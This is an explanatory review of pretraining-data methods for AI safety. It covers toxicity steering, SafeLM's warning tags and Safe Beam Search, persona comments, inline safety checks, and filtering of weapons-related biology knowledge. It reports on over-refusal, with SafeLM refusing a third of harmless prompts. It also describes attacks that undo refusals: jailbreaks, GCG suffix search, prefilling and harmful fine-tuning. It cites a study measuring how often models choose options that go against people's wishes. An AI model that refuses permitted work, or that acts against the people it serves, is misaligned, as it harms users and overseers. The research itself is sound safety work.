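Developers can also leave bad examples in the corpus without tags and correct the model after pretraining. They then don't need a classifier to sort the training data, so no harmless pages are removed or mistagged. Li and colleagues went further and added toxic posts to a fairly clean corpus. The resulting models were more toxic at first but easier to correct.

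They started from evidence that post-training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without erasing it, and that later fine-tuning can unintentionally bring the toxic output back. They argue that if the ability survives post-training anyway, the model might as well learn toxicity thoroughly in pretraining, so that a developer can find it inside the model and suppress it precisely.

### Why rare features are hard to isolate

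A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many features of a text, such as toxicity, seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the farther the point lies in the toxicity direction, the more toxic the text. But a space with d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, and a model must represent far more features than that. Some of the directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition.

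Overlap causes trouble for steering, which shifts the activations along a chosen direction while the model generates text. Let a be the activations, v the toxicity direction and w the direction of some other feature, with v and w both of length 1. In simplified form, steering away from toxicity with strength α changes the activations and the other feature as follows:

$$a' = a - \alpha v, \qquad w \cdot a' = w \cdot a - \alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

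If v · w is 0.8, then lowering toxicity by 4 also lowers the other feature by 3.2. If that feature were informal speech, the model would become stiffer as well as more polite. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Li and colleagues hypothesized that features that are rare in the training data end up more entangled. They tested this on tiny models with only four dimensions, trained on artificial sequences. Three generators each cycled through the same four symbols in a different order. This gave 12 distinct sequences, each of which counted as a feature. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the highest entanglement score cannot be below √(8/44), or about 0.43. They varied how much data one generator contributed and trained ten models at each setting.

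The features of the two common generators had an average entanglement of about 0.8. The rare generator's features were more entangled, but the difference shrank quickly as that generator's share of the data grew. By analogy, a model trained on clean text has few toxic examples to learn from, so it may represent toxicity in nearly the same direction as something unrelated and more common.

Research on facts supports part of this. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to represent a relation such as "capital of" as a direction when the terms it links, such as France and Paris, often appear together in pretraining. But extra data can't remove all overlap, because some interference is unavoidable when there are more independent features than dimensions, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model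 Steering* (2026) points out. Separating toxicity from nearby features may push other features closer together.

### Toxicity inside the larger models

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open billion-parameter model, from scratch. They gave every model the same amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0% to 25%, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each setting.

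They treat C4 as almost free of toxic text. How toxic it appears depends on the version and the classifier, and Longpre and colleagues found that about a quarter of their copy scored above 0.5 on Perspective API. The 0% model, called the clean model below, was therefore probably trained on some insults. The experiment tests the effect of adding a large, concentrated amount of toxic text.

The 4chan posts did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% without 4chan posts to 32.8% when they made up 20% of the training data, then fell to 31.4% when they made up 25%. Random guessing scores 25%, so MMLU is not very informative for models this weak. The average over eight easier benchmarks stayed between 0.51 and 0.52.

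To test whether the models represented toxicity more clearly, Li and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish toxic from harmless Toxigen texts. They trained one probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. On average, probes on the 25% model were about one percentage point more accurate than probes on the clean model. The 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which is more useful because steering changes only the heads where toxicity is easiest to read.

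The probes measure how well a direction separates toxic from harmless text. They don't measure entanglement, which depends on how close that direction lies to the directions of other features, and nobody can list all of those for a real model. Separability also doesn't reliably predict how well steering works, according to earlier work cited in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. Li and colleagues chose the 25% model for the probes, but in their results it was harder to steer than the 10% model.

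Li and colleagues also looked up the 50 vocabulary entries closest to each model's toxicity direction, using probes trained on labeled online comments. They counted about 6 toxic words for the clean model and 11 for the 25% model. But the clean model's list includes "Gay", and the 25% model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews". This can happen because a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up whatever else tends to occur with the target, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. Steering away from such a direction might make a model avoid mentioning these groups, as the toxicity filters in earlier studies did. Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on harmless text about minorities.

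### Correcting the clean model and the 10% model

Li and colleagues steered 30 heads in each model at three strengths (4, 8 and 12). They also tried prompting the models to be respectful and unbiased, supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

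Each model continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Gehman and colleagues' RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if the correction damages the model's general ability to predict text.

| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
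|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
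| Preference optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 10% model was more toxic than the clean model on both sets before correction, but less toxic after every correction. Weak steering cut its Toxigen score by two thirds and raised its loss by only 0.03, which is about 3% higher perplexity. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output on Toxigen, but it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity that would make the model a poor choice for most purposes.

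The advantage is less impressive on RealToxicityPrompts. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 10% model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33), possibly because Toxigen also supplied the texts for the probes. If the steering directions came from those probes, as the description of the method suggests, RealToxicityPrompts is the fairer test.

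The losses also fit the entanglement hypothesis less well than the toxicity scores do. If the toxicity direction overlaps less with other features, steering should do less damage, but at the medium and strong settings the loss rose about twice as much in the 10% model as in the clean one. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the same nominal strength may have shifted the 10% model further. Still, the table can't show that lower entanglement caused the better results.

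Supervised fine-tuning benefited little from the 4chan posts. The 10% model started out much more toxic, but after fine-tuning the two models were less than 2 points apart on Toxigen. Preference optimization benefited far more, and on RealToxicityPrompts it reduced toxicity more than medium steering did, with a much lower loss. It also changes the model's parameters permanently, so generating text requires no separate steering step.

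Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack that uses a model's parameters to search for prompts that produce harmful answers. Steering made both models harder to attack, the 10% model somewhat more so.

### The comparison with tagging

MEDA and INST, the two tagging methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues, scored 22.02 and 18.99 on Toxigen, with losses of 2.71 and 2.73. The weakly steered 10% model was less toxic than both and had a lower loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the tagged models (28.32 and 30.09) were barely better than the uncorrected clean model. Taken at face value, these results are evidence against Korbak and colleagues' conclusion that feedback from the start works better than later correction.

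But this may not have been a fair trial of tagging. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the tagged models trained on any 4chan posts. If they trained only on C4, few documents would have carried a bad tag, and the good tag would have meant little more than "ordinary web text". Li and colleagues also describe MEDA as adding the toxicity score itself to each text, a method Prabhumoye and colleagues had found far less effective than their two fixed tags. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same mixture with 10% 4chan posts, with every post tagged "bad" and every C4 document tagged "good".

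Such a model might not differ much from the one they trained, because 4chan posts share a format, a vocabulary and a tone that act as something like a natural tag. A model can learn to recognize the source from these features without a label. At generation time, a polite instruction makes the text less likely to be from 4chan, so the model is less likely to continue it like a 4chan post. This would explain why the instruction reduced the 10% model's RealToxicityPrompts score by 21 points and the clean model's by almost nothing.

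If this explanation is right, the results apply less to ordinary web data, where an insult may appear within an otherwise normal page. Adding 10% harmless posts from a forum with an equally distinctive style would help test the explanation, as would scattering the same amount of toxic text through ordinary documents.

### Does bad data lead to good models?

Li and colleagues tested one small model design, trained on very little text by current standards, and only one kind of harm. Their evidence is much narrower than their claim to have definitively answered whether developers should filter toxic data.

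Even in this setup, more toxic text helped only up to a point. Steered toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan posts and rose beyond that, although it stayed below the clean model's level. With both kinds of further training, Toxigen scores were lowest at 15%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share of toxic text by experiment.

It is also unclear whether the share or the absolute amount of 4chan text matters. Ten percent of a three-trillion-token corpus would be 300 billion tokens, more than ten times the whole training set in this experiment. If the roughly two billion 4chan tokens in the 10% model's training data are enough at any scale, they would make up less than 0.1% of such a corpus. An unfiltered crawl might already contain that much, in which case the practical lesson would be to filter less rather than add 4chan posts.

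Other kinds of harm may not respond to steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which many behaviors could not be steered at any layer or strength, and steering some of them had the opposite of the intended effect. Filtering out unwanted knowledge can even make a model easier to control later. Rathi and Radford found this when they removed medical words, but when they used loss masking instead, the model refused medical questions slightly less often than an unfiltered one. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports that image generators produced more unsafe output when their training data contained more unsafe images, and that removing those images did not measurably reduce quality.

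No direct replication or rebuttal of the 4chan experiment appears to have come out by October 2026. The closest test is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which used 6.9-billion-parameter models and a different kind of bad text, synthetic documents about AI systems that act against people's wishes. It measured how often a model chose the harmful option in two-choice scenarios.

| Documents about misbehaving AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
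|---|---|---|
| None added | 45% | 35% |
| Added throughout training | 51% | 27% |
| Added in the last 9% of training | 67% | 45% |
| Added in the last 1% of training | 74% | 46% |

Adding the documents throughout training made the base model worse but the corrected model better, as the 4chan posts did. The corrected model also did better than one trained on data with discussion of AI filtered out (31%). When the documents were added only near the end, the model was still worse after correction. This suggests that bad data helps only if it is added early, but the late additions were also much smaller, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. The study trained only one model per setting, and *Alignment Pretraining* offers Li and colleagues' account only as a possible explanation.

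The approach also depends on someone applying the correction. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering off, and the model would then score 20% higher for toxicity than the clean one on Toxigen and 48% higher on RealToxicityPrompts. Preference optimization is harder to omit because it is part of the released parameters, but Li and colleagues cite evidence that a simple shift in the fine-tuned model's activations can override it. A clear toxicity direction could also help someone produce abusive output by adding the direction instead of subtracting it. Li and colleagues did not test how toxic the 10% model would become if steered that way.

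## SafeLM's warning tags, rewriting and filtering

The 4chan experiment added bad text to the corpus and relied on correcting the model afterwards. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead changed the bad text itself to train SafeLM, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote some of the text, turned some into refusals and put warning tags into unsafe passages. They argue that post-training suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, so developers should train a model on safe presentations of harmful subjects from the start.

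The SafeLM researchers first scored the corpus from 0 (safe) to 5. Two classifiers scored each text, one a general language model with a scoring prompt and the other a small model trained on scores from GPT-4o-mini, and the higher score counted. Using the higher score catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that when another language model rechecked documents that a released SafeLM classifier had scored 5, it judged 61% of them harmless.

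Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, rewrote the text that scored 1 to 3. It used 12 prompts, with formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures. Its instructions were to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own. One original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent explains what lynching was and how it grew out of racism. The part of this conversation that Maini and colleagues print mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, so rewriting can lose facts too. The rewritten corpus contains more than 100 billion tokens.

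Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. Llama 3.1-8B then turned these dialogues into moral education articles written like ordinary educational web pages.

### The warning token

SafeLM's tag is a single special token that stands for "potentially unsafe content". Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages, about once for every 20 tokens (5%), and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the safest model.

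Users of CTRL put a control code in front of a text to request a certain kind of writing, and Korbak and colleagues used their "good" token the same way. Nobody puts SafeLM's warning token in a prompt. The model learns to predict it like any other token, and the prediction serves as a built-in detector. If the model fits its data perfectly, then

$$p(\text{warning next} \mid \text{text}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe passage} \mid \text{text})$$

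A warning probability of 0.04 would mean an 80% probability that the passage is unsafe, and the warning probability can't go much above 0.05. Getting this probability takes one run of the model, whereas using CTRL as a classifier takes one run per control code. Because warnings can fall anywhere in an unsafe passage, the warning probability also rises to some extent after a harmless opening that often leads to unsafe text.

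The warning token gives little protection in ordinary generation. Unsafe passages in the training data continue after each warning, so a model that generates the token will probably continue in the same way. A developer could stop the output at the first warning, but that warning may come late. Even a model that identified the passage as unsafe with certainty would generate 20 tokens without a warning 36% of the time (0.95^20).

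### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues therefore wrote a decoder, the procedure that chooses tokens from the model's probabilities, which reads the warning probability without waiting for the warning to appear. It is a variant of beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel. With k candidates, each step of Safe Beam Search works as follows:

1. Extend every candidate with each of its N most likely next tokens, which gives k × N longer candidates.
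2. For each of these, compute the probability of the whole text and the probability that the next token would be the warning.
3. Discard the half with the highest warning probabilities.
4. From the other half, keep the k most probable texts and start again.

At the end, the decoder outputs the most probable text that is left.

Suppose the prompt is "My neighbor's dog barks all night, so I will", k is 2 and N is 3. The two current candidates continue with "get" (probability 0.30) and "talk" (0.20). The numbers in this example are invented.

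| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of a warning next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| get even | 0.150 | 0.030 | Discarded in step 3 |
| talk to | 0.140 | 0.002 | Kept |
| get revenge | 0.060 | 0.040 | Discarded in step 3 |
| get earplugs | 0.030 | 0.001 | Kept |
| talk with | 0.020 | 0.002 | Dropped in step 4 |
| talk loudly | 0.010 | 0.004 | Discarded in step 3 |

Ordinary beam search would have kept the two most probable texts, "get even" and "talk to", but Safe Beam Search keeps "talk to" and "get earplugs".

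"Talk loudly" is almost certainly harmless, but the decoder discards it because it always discards half of the candidates. The rule has no fixed limit for danger, so if a prompt makes every candidate dangerous, the less dangerous half survives. The method also takes more computing power than ordinary beam search, because step 2 runs the model on all k × N candidates, not just the k it keeps.

### Adding the components one at a time

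To see what each component contributed, Maini and colleagues trained several models and measured each one's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with. All the models had the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusals. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The problems are harmless, but such fine-tuning is known to weaken a model's refusals.

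| Pretraining data | Attack success after math fine-tuning | Average of nine ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| All of these, plus warning tags and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% | not reported |

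Before the math fine-tuning, attack success was close to zero both for a model with standard pretraining and for one with the safety measures. But before any post-training, when the prompt was the beginning of a harmful text, the standard base model produced a harmful continuation 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%.

Training on safe text alone made the final model easier to attack than training on everything. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it, and Tan and colleagues make the same argument for rewriting. The result is evidence against strict filtering, but it doesn't show that all filtering makes models easier to attack. Only text with a score of 0 counted as safe, which is a very demanding standard. In the corpus used for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 22.6% of the documents scored 1 or more on a similar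 classifier, while only 4.7% scored 3 or more. Maini and colleagues did not test a filter that removes only the worst text.

The SafeLM paper describes moral education as bringing the largest gain, but its figures don't support this. Moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals. The components were added in a fixed order, so each gain also depends on what was already in the data. Moral education might have lowered attack success more if it had been added first.

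The last row changes both the training data and the decoder, and no model in the series had tags without the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. So we can't tell from the drop from 20.0% to 8.4% what tagging alone would do, or whether it would beat filtering. Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tag only in post-training, after standard pretraining, and attacks then succeeded about 30% of the time. They conclude that tagging has to start in pretraining. But the 30% model apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had brought the rate down to 20.0% without tags.

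None of the data changes affected general ability much. The safe-only model's benchmark average was only 0.1 points below the unfiltered model's, although Maini and colleagues warn that a safe-only corpus risks losing a lot of factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the safe-only model scored 34.6% and the unfiltered model 35.2%. With the rewritten text added, which was meant partly to preserve facts, the score was 33.0%. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that rewriting saved knowledge that the filter had removed.

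A model can also resist attacks by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests on touchy subjects and found that safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports a less favorable result on other tests. SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for the paper's own models of the same size. With the paper's post-training, SafeLM's base model refused 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Much of the excess refusal, and some of the safety, therefore came from SafeLM's post-training rather than its pretraining data.

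### When to start

Sam and colleagues, who had all worked on SafeLM, tested when to introduce this package. They introduced it either at the start of pretraining or after a phase of training on safe text only, and they also trained a filtered model without it. They ran the experiment with and without the warning tags, and the table lists the starting points that worked best.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Safe Beam Search |
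|---|---|---|
| Base model | after 20% or 60% of pretraining | from the start |
| After safety training | after 20% or 60% | from the start |
| After math fine-tuning | after about 20% | from the start |
| Automated attack | little difference | after 20% or 60% |

The automated attack is GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that, when appended to a harmful request, makes a model comply. Safe Beam Search works best with tags from the start, except against GCG. This exception matters to developers who expect determined attackers.

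Sam and colleagues suggest that long exposure to the tags gives Safe Beam Search more accurate warning probabilities. Consistent with this, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated safe from unsafe text most easily in models that had tags from the start. For ordinary sampling, the researchers suggest that a model benefits from learning the basics of language before any safety training. Another possible reason is that a model with tags from the start also trains longest on the unsafe passages that carry them, and ordinary sampling, unlike Safe Beam Search, does not steer away from those passages.

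The starting point also changed how much safety data each model was trained on. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this data didn't consistently make a model safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation.

The study provides a second test of how filtering affects a model's knowledge. On TriviaQA, the model with the package from the start scored 12.7% and the filtered model scored 6.0%. These scores are far below those Maini and colleagues reported, so the two sets of tests probably differed. The gap between the two models is also hard to attribute to the filter, because the model that got the package after 60% of pretraining scored 5.8%, no better than the filtered one, even though it trained on rewritten text for the last 40%.

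Unlike *Safety Pretraining*, the study has no model trained on unfiltered data, so the filtered model's poor result with ordinary sampling doesn't mean filtering is worse than doing nothing. The study also has no model trained on tagged text without the rewritten material.

### Comments in the voice of the future assistant

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* kept the harmful documents and added short comments to them. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and harm, and had a language model comment on each document in light of them. The comments are in the first person and average 53 tokens. Each one appears at a random point in its document, after a special token that marks a change of speaker, and refers only to the text before it. The researchers added comments to every document with a harm rating of 3 or more and to an equal amount of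 harmless text, which together made up about a tenth of all documents. The model can't use a comment when predicting the text that follows it, so it learns the document as if the comment were not there.

The comments are meant to create a persona, a character with consistent values, that the model can later adopt. In post-training, the model learns to answer users in the same voice, after the same special token.

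The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had comments throughout pretraining, another only in its final stage, and a third in both. The researchers compared these with a plain model and a filtered one, which used loss masking on the harmful documents. This had much the same effect as deleting the documents, except that no other text replaced them.

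All the models with comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than the plain and filtered models. Adding the comments only in the final stage worked at least as well against jailbreaks as having them throughout. The timing mattered more for values. In two-choice moral dilemmas about AI, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the plain model and 19 points less often than the model with late comments. Filtering brought no comparable improvement.

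The 18-point gain fell to only about 2 points with a smaller model and a fifth of the training text. It also appeared only when the post-training answers were in the persona's voice. All the models had the same post-training, but it suited the ones already trained in that voice. The researchers measured the gain by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each option, rather than letting them answer freely, because models this small often hedge or refuse.

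In one of the smaller experiments, the researchers kept the comments but stopped training the model to produce the harmful documents. It then did little better than a plain model on questions about the constitution. Leaving comments on only the harmful documents, or only the harmless ones, also weakened the effect. The comments apparently work best when the model learns the harmful text along with them, which filtering prevents.

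Further training on chemistry lessons easily destroyed the resistance to jailbreaks. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and comments from the start gave no clear protection. Mixing in a few of the original safety examples, equal to 5% of the chemistry lessons, brought the rate back to about 2%.

The study includes a plain filtered version of its own models but no tagged version. It tests SafeLM both as released and with the study's own post-training, but SafeLM was trained on ten times as much text as the comparison models.

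### Safety checks between passages

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the 4chan experiment, criticize the random placement of SafeLM's warnings. A warning can come before the unsafe words it refers to, so it doesn't judge what the model has just written, and the method depends on a special decoder. They instead split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and followed each segment with a small classifier's verdict, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the type of harm. They added the end-of-text token after each "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to stop when it has written something unsafe, and ordinary decoding is enough.

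Li and colleagues first compared this with filtering and rewriting in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Some statements in the corpus go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and others go from an effect to a drug ("heart failure can be caused by drug B"). Patients could use the first kind to learn about side effects, but a poisoner could use the second kind to choose a drug. Li and colleagues count only the second kind as harmful, and only when the effect is dangerous. They trained small models of 135 million parameters and attacked them in two ways, by writing the first word of their replies and by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

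| Method | Attack success, first word supplied | Attack success after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite the harmful statements | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a dangerous effect | near zero | near zero |
| Remove the harmful statements and add safety checks | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The filter failed because the model could still infer dangerous information from the remaining text. For example, a model that has read that drug B leads to heart failure can work out which drug causes heart failure. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%, compared with 75.0% with safety checks.

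Rewriting did worse than filtering in Li and colleagues' experiment, whereas in Maini and colleagues' it did better than training on safe text alone. This may be because Li and colleagues' rewriting template calls the effect dangerous but presumably still names the drug, which is the fact an attacker wants. Inferring one direction from the other is also unusually simple in their world, so the experiment shows that harmful knowledge can survive a filter but not how often this happens with real text.

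The experiments on real text used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The same checks were also put into the post-training answers. The model with checks, a standard model and SafeLM all refused nearly all direct harmful requests. The model with checks was the hardest to break by writing the start of a harmful answer for it or by using GCG.

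After the models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against both SafeLM and the standard model, more than 60% of the time against SafeLM with Safe Beam Search, and 7% of the time against the model with checks. SafeLM had different pretraining and post-training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of tag. Li and colleagues also didn't train a model on a filtered version of the same web pages, although the pages had already been through a quality filter.

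In a better-controlled comparison, one model's pretraining text was left unchanged and the checks were added only in post-training. It recognized 80.4% of unsafe answers, compared with 91.2% for the model that had checks in both stages, but it raised slightly fewer false alarms. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also erased its checking behavior much faster than the other model's.

The 7% result depends on two safeguards that only a company hosting the model can apply. One mixes about 30 of the model's original post-training examples into the customer's fine-tuning data, which Li and colleagues did for all the models. The other, which only their own model could use, makes every reply begin with the token that opens a safety check. When they removed both, attack success against their model rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning. They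 also tried adding a short hint to each check about how one segment leads to the next, but this didn't prevent the loss of safety.

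## Removing dangerous knowledge and stories of misaligned AI

A model that learns to write "unsafe" after a dangerous passage also learns the passage. This is tolerable for insults, because a model needs some knowledge of them to recognize abuse, but much less tolerable for technical information that could help someone make a weapon. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) object to conditional training because the model still acquires harmful knowledge that a jailbreak might bring out.

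A tag can at most control when a model uses dangerous knowledge. Filtering aims to keep that knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker has to supply it. Three recent studies tested how well filtering works, using multiple-choice questions or a harmless substitute subject. None trained a tagged model for comparison, so the case against tagging here rests on the reasoning above rather than a measured difference.

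### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, describes an attempt to keep models from learning a dangerous part of biology by filtering their pretraining data. The full filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Every document containing fewer than two of these terms was let through, which was about 92% of the pretraining corpus. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents separates the dangerous documents from ordinary biology. Checking for key terms takes little computing power and leaves the classifier only a small part of the corpus to read, so the classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

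They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strong filter removed every document that the word list flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the final 50 billion it also used the classifier, which kept nearly half of the flagged documents. The strong filter therefore probably removed a lot of harmless biology text.

To test what the model didn't know, the researchers used the biology part of WMDP, a public test with four options per question. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so a model can beat chance without knowing the subject. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer separately.

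With the options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. With the options visible, they did worse than the unfiltered model but somewhat better than models with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. The researchers found no noticeable loss from filtering on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

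### Teaching the missing subject back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the subject the developer removed. To simulate this, the researchers fine-tuned their models for two passes over the 24,453 documents, or 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained resistant to this training throughout. *Deep Ignorance* reports a more than tenfold improvement over earlier post-training defenses, which had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

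The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

The 305 million tokens are few in absolute terms, less than 0.06% of the number used in pretraining, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. *Deep Ignorance* argues that the real obstacle for an attacker is finding good training text, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But the researchers don't know how the cost of such text relates to the success of an attack. The filter also had an advantage it might not have elsewhere, because its word list came from the same documents the researchers used in the attack.

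Filtering did not stop models from answering questions when the prompt contained the answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a reader could easily answer from the summary of a scientific paper, and supplied the summary with each question. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one, because they could read the facts they lacked in the summary. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied answers, and combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then supplied the answer with each question.

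This is less serious if a person already has the right passage, since they can read it without a model, than if an agent with a search tool could find passages the person would have missed. The ability to learn from a prompt could even be useful to a company that hosts its own model. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that such a company could connect the model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

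The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the documents with either subtle or obvious errors, and added the results to the final stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

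### How Anthropic's filter achieved a 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested a filter that removes information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They pretrained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. To keep the number of examples equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool instead of repeating documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%.

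They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} = 0.33$$

In other words, the filtered model answered about three fewer questions correctly per hundred. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it makes the percentage sensitive to small errors. Both accuracies have a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 22% and 44%.

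The unfiltered model also had very little relevant knowledge to begin with. Its 33.7% is well below the 46% that the longest-option rule scores on WMDP's biology questions, so a change of three points might partly reflect how the model answers multiple-choice questions. The evidence is stronger that the filter did no significant damage to general knowledge, code, prose, or harmless chemistry and biology. Results for math were noisier. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

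The researchers had no labeled documents, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones and tested classifiers on those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

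But when Chen and colleagues combined the two classifiers in a two-step filter, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model with no filtering. The small classifier alone worked well. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the artificial ones, which would make a classifier's score on artificial documents a poor guide to how well it filters.

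### Hiding tokens instead of deleting documents

A document filter loses the harmless parts of a flagged document along with the harmful ones. Rathi and Radford avoided this in their experiments on medical text by flagging single tokens, which they treated in two ways. With loss masking, the objective becomes

$$L_{\text{masked}}(x) = \sum_j m_j \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

where m_j is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", the model would read "inserted the catheter" and use it to predict "before lunch", but training would never reward it for producing the medical phrase. The other method, removal, also gives flagged tokens zero weight, but replaces each one with a placeholder so that the model can't read it either.

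Loss masking keeps the sentence intact, which should help the model learn the harmless part. But a model that reads medical words may still learn something about what they mean. Removing those words prevents this but leaves the text full of gaps.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters and varying the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed the models' ability to predict biology papers less than document filtering did. Predicting biology papers is a demanding test because biology is so close to medicine.

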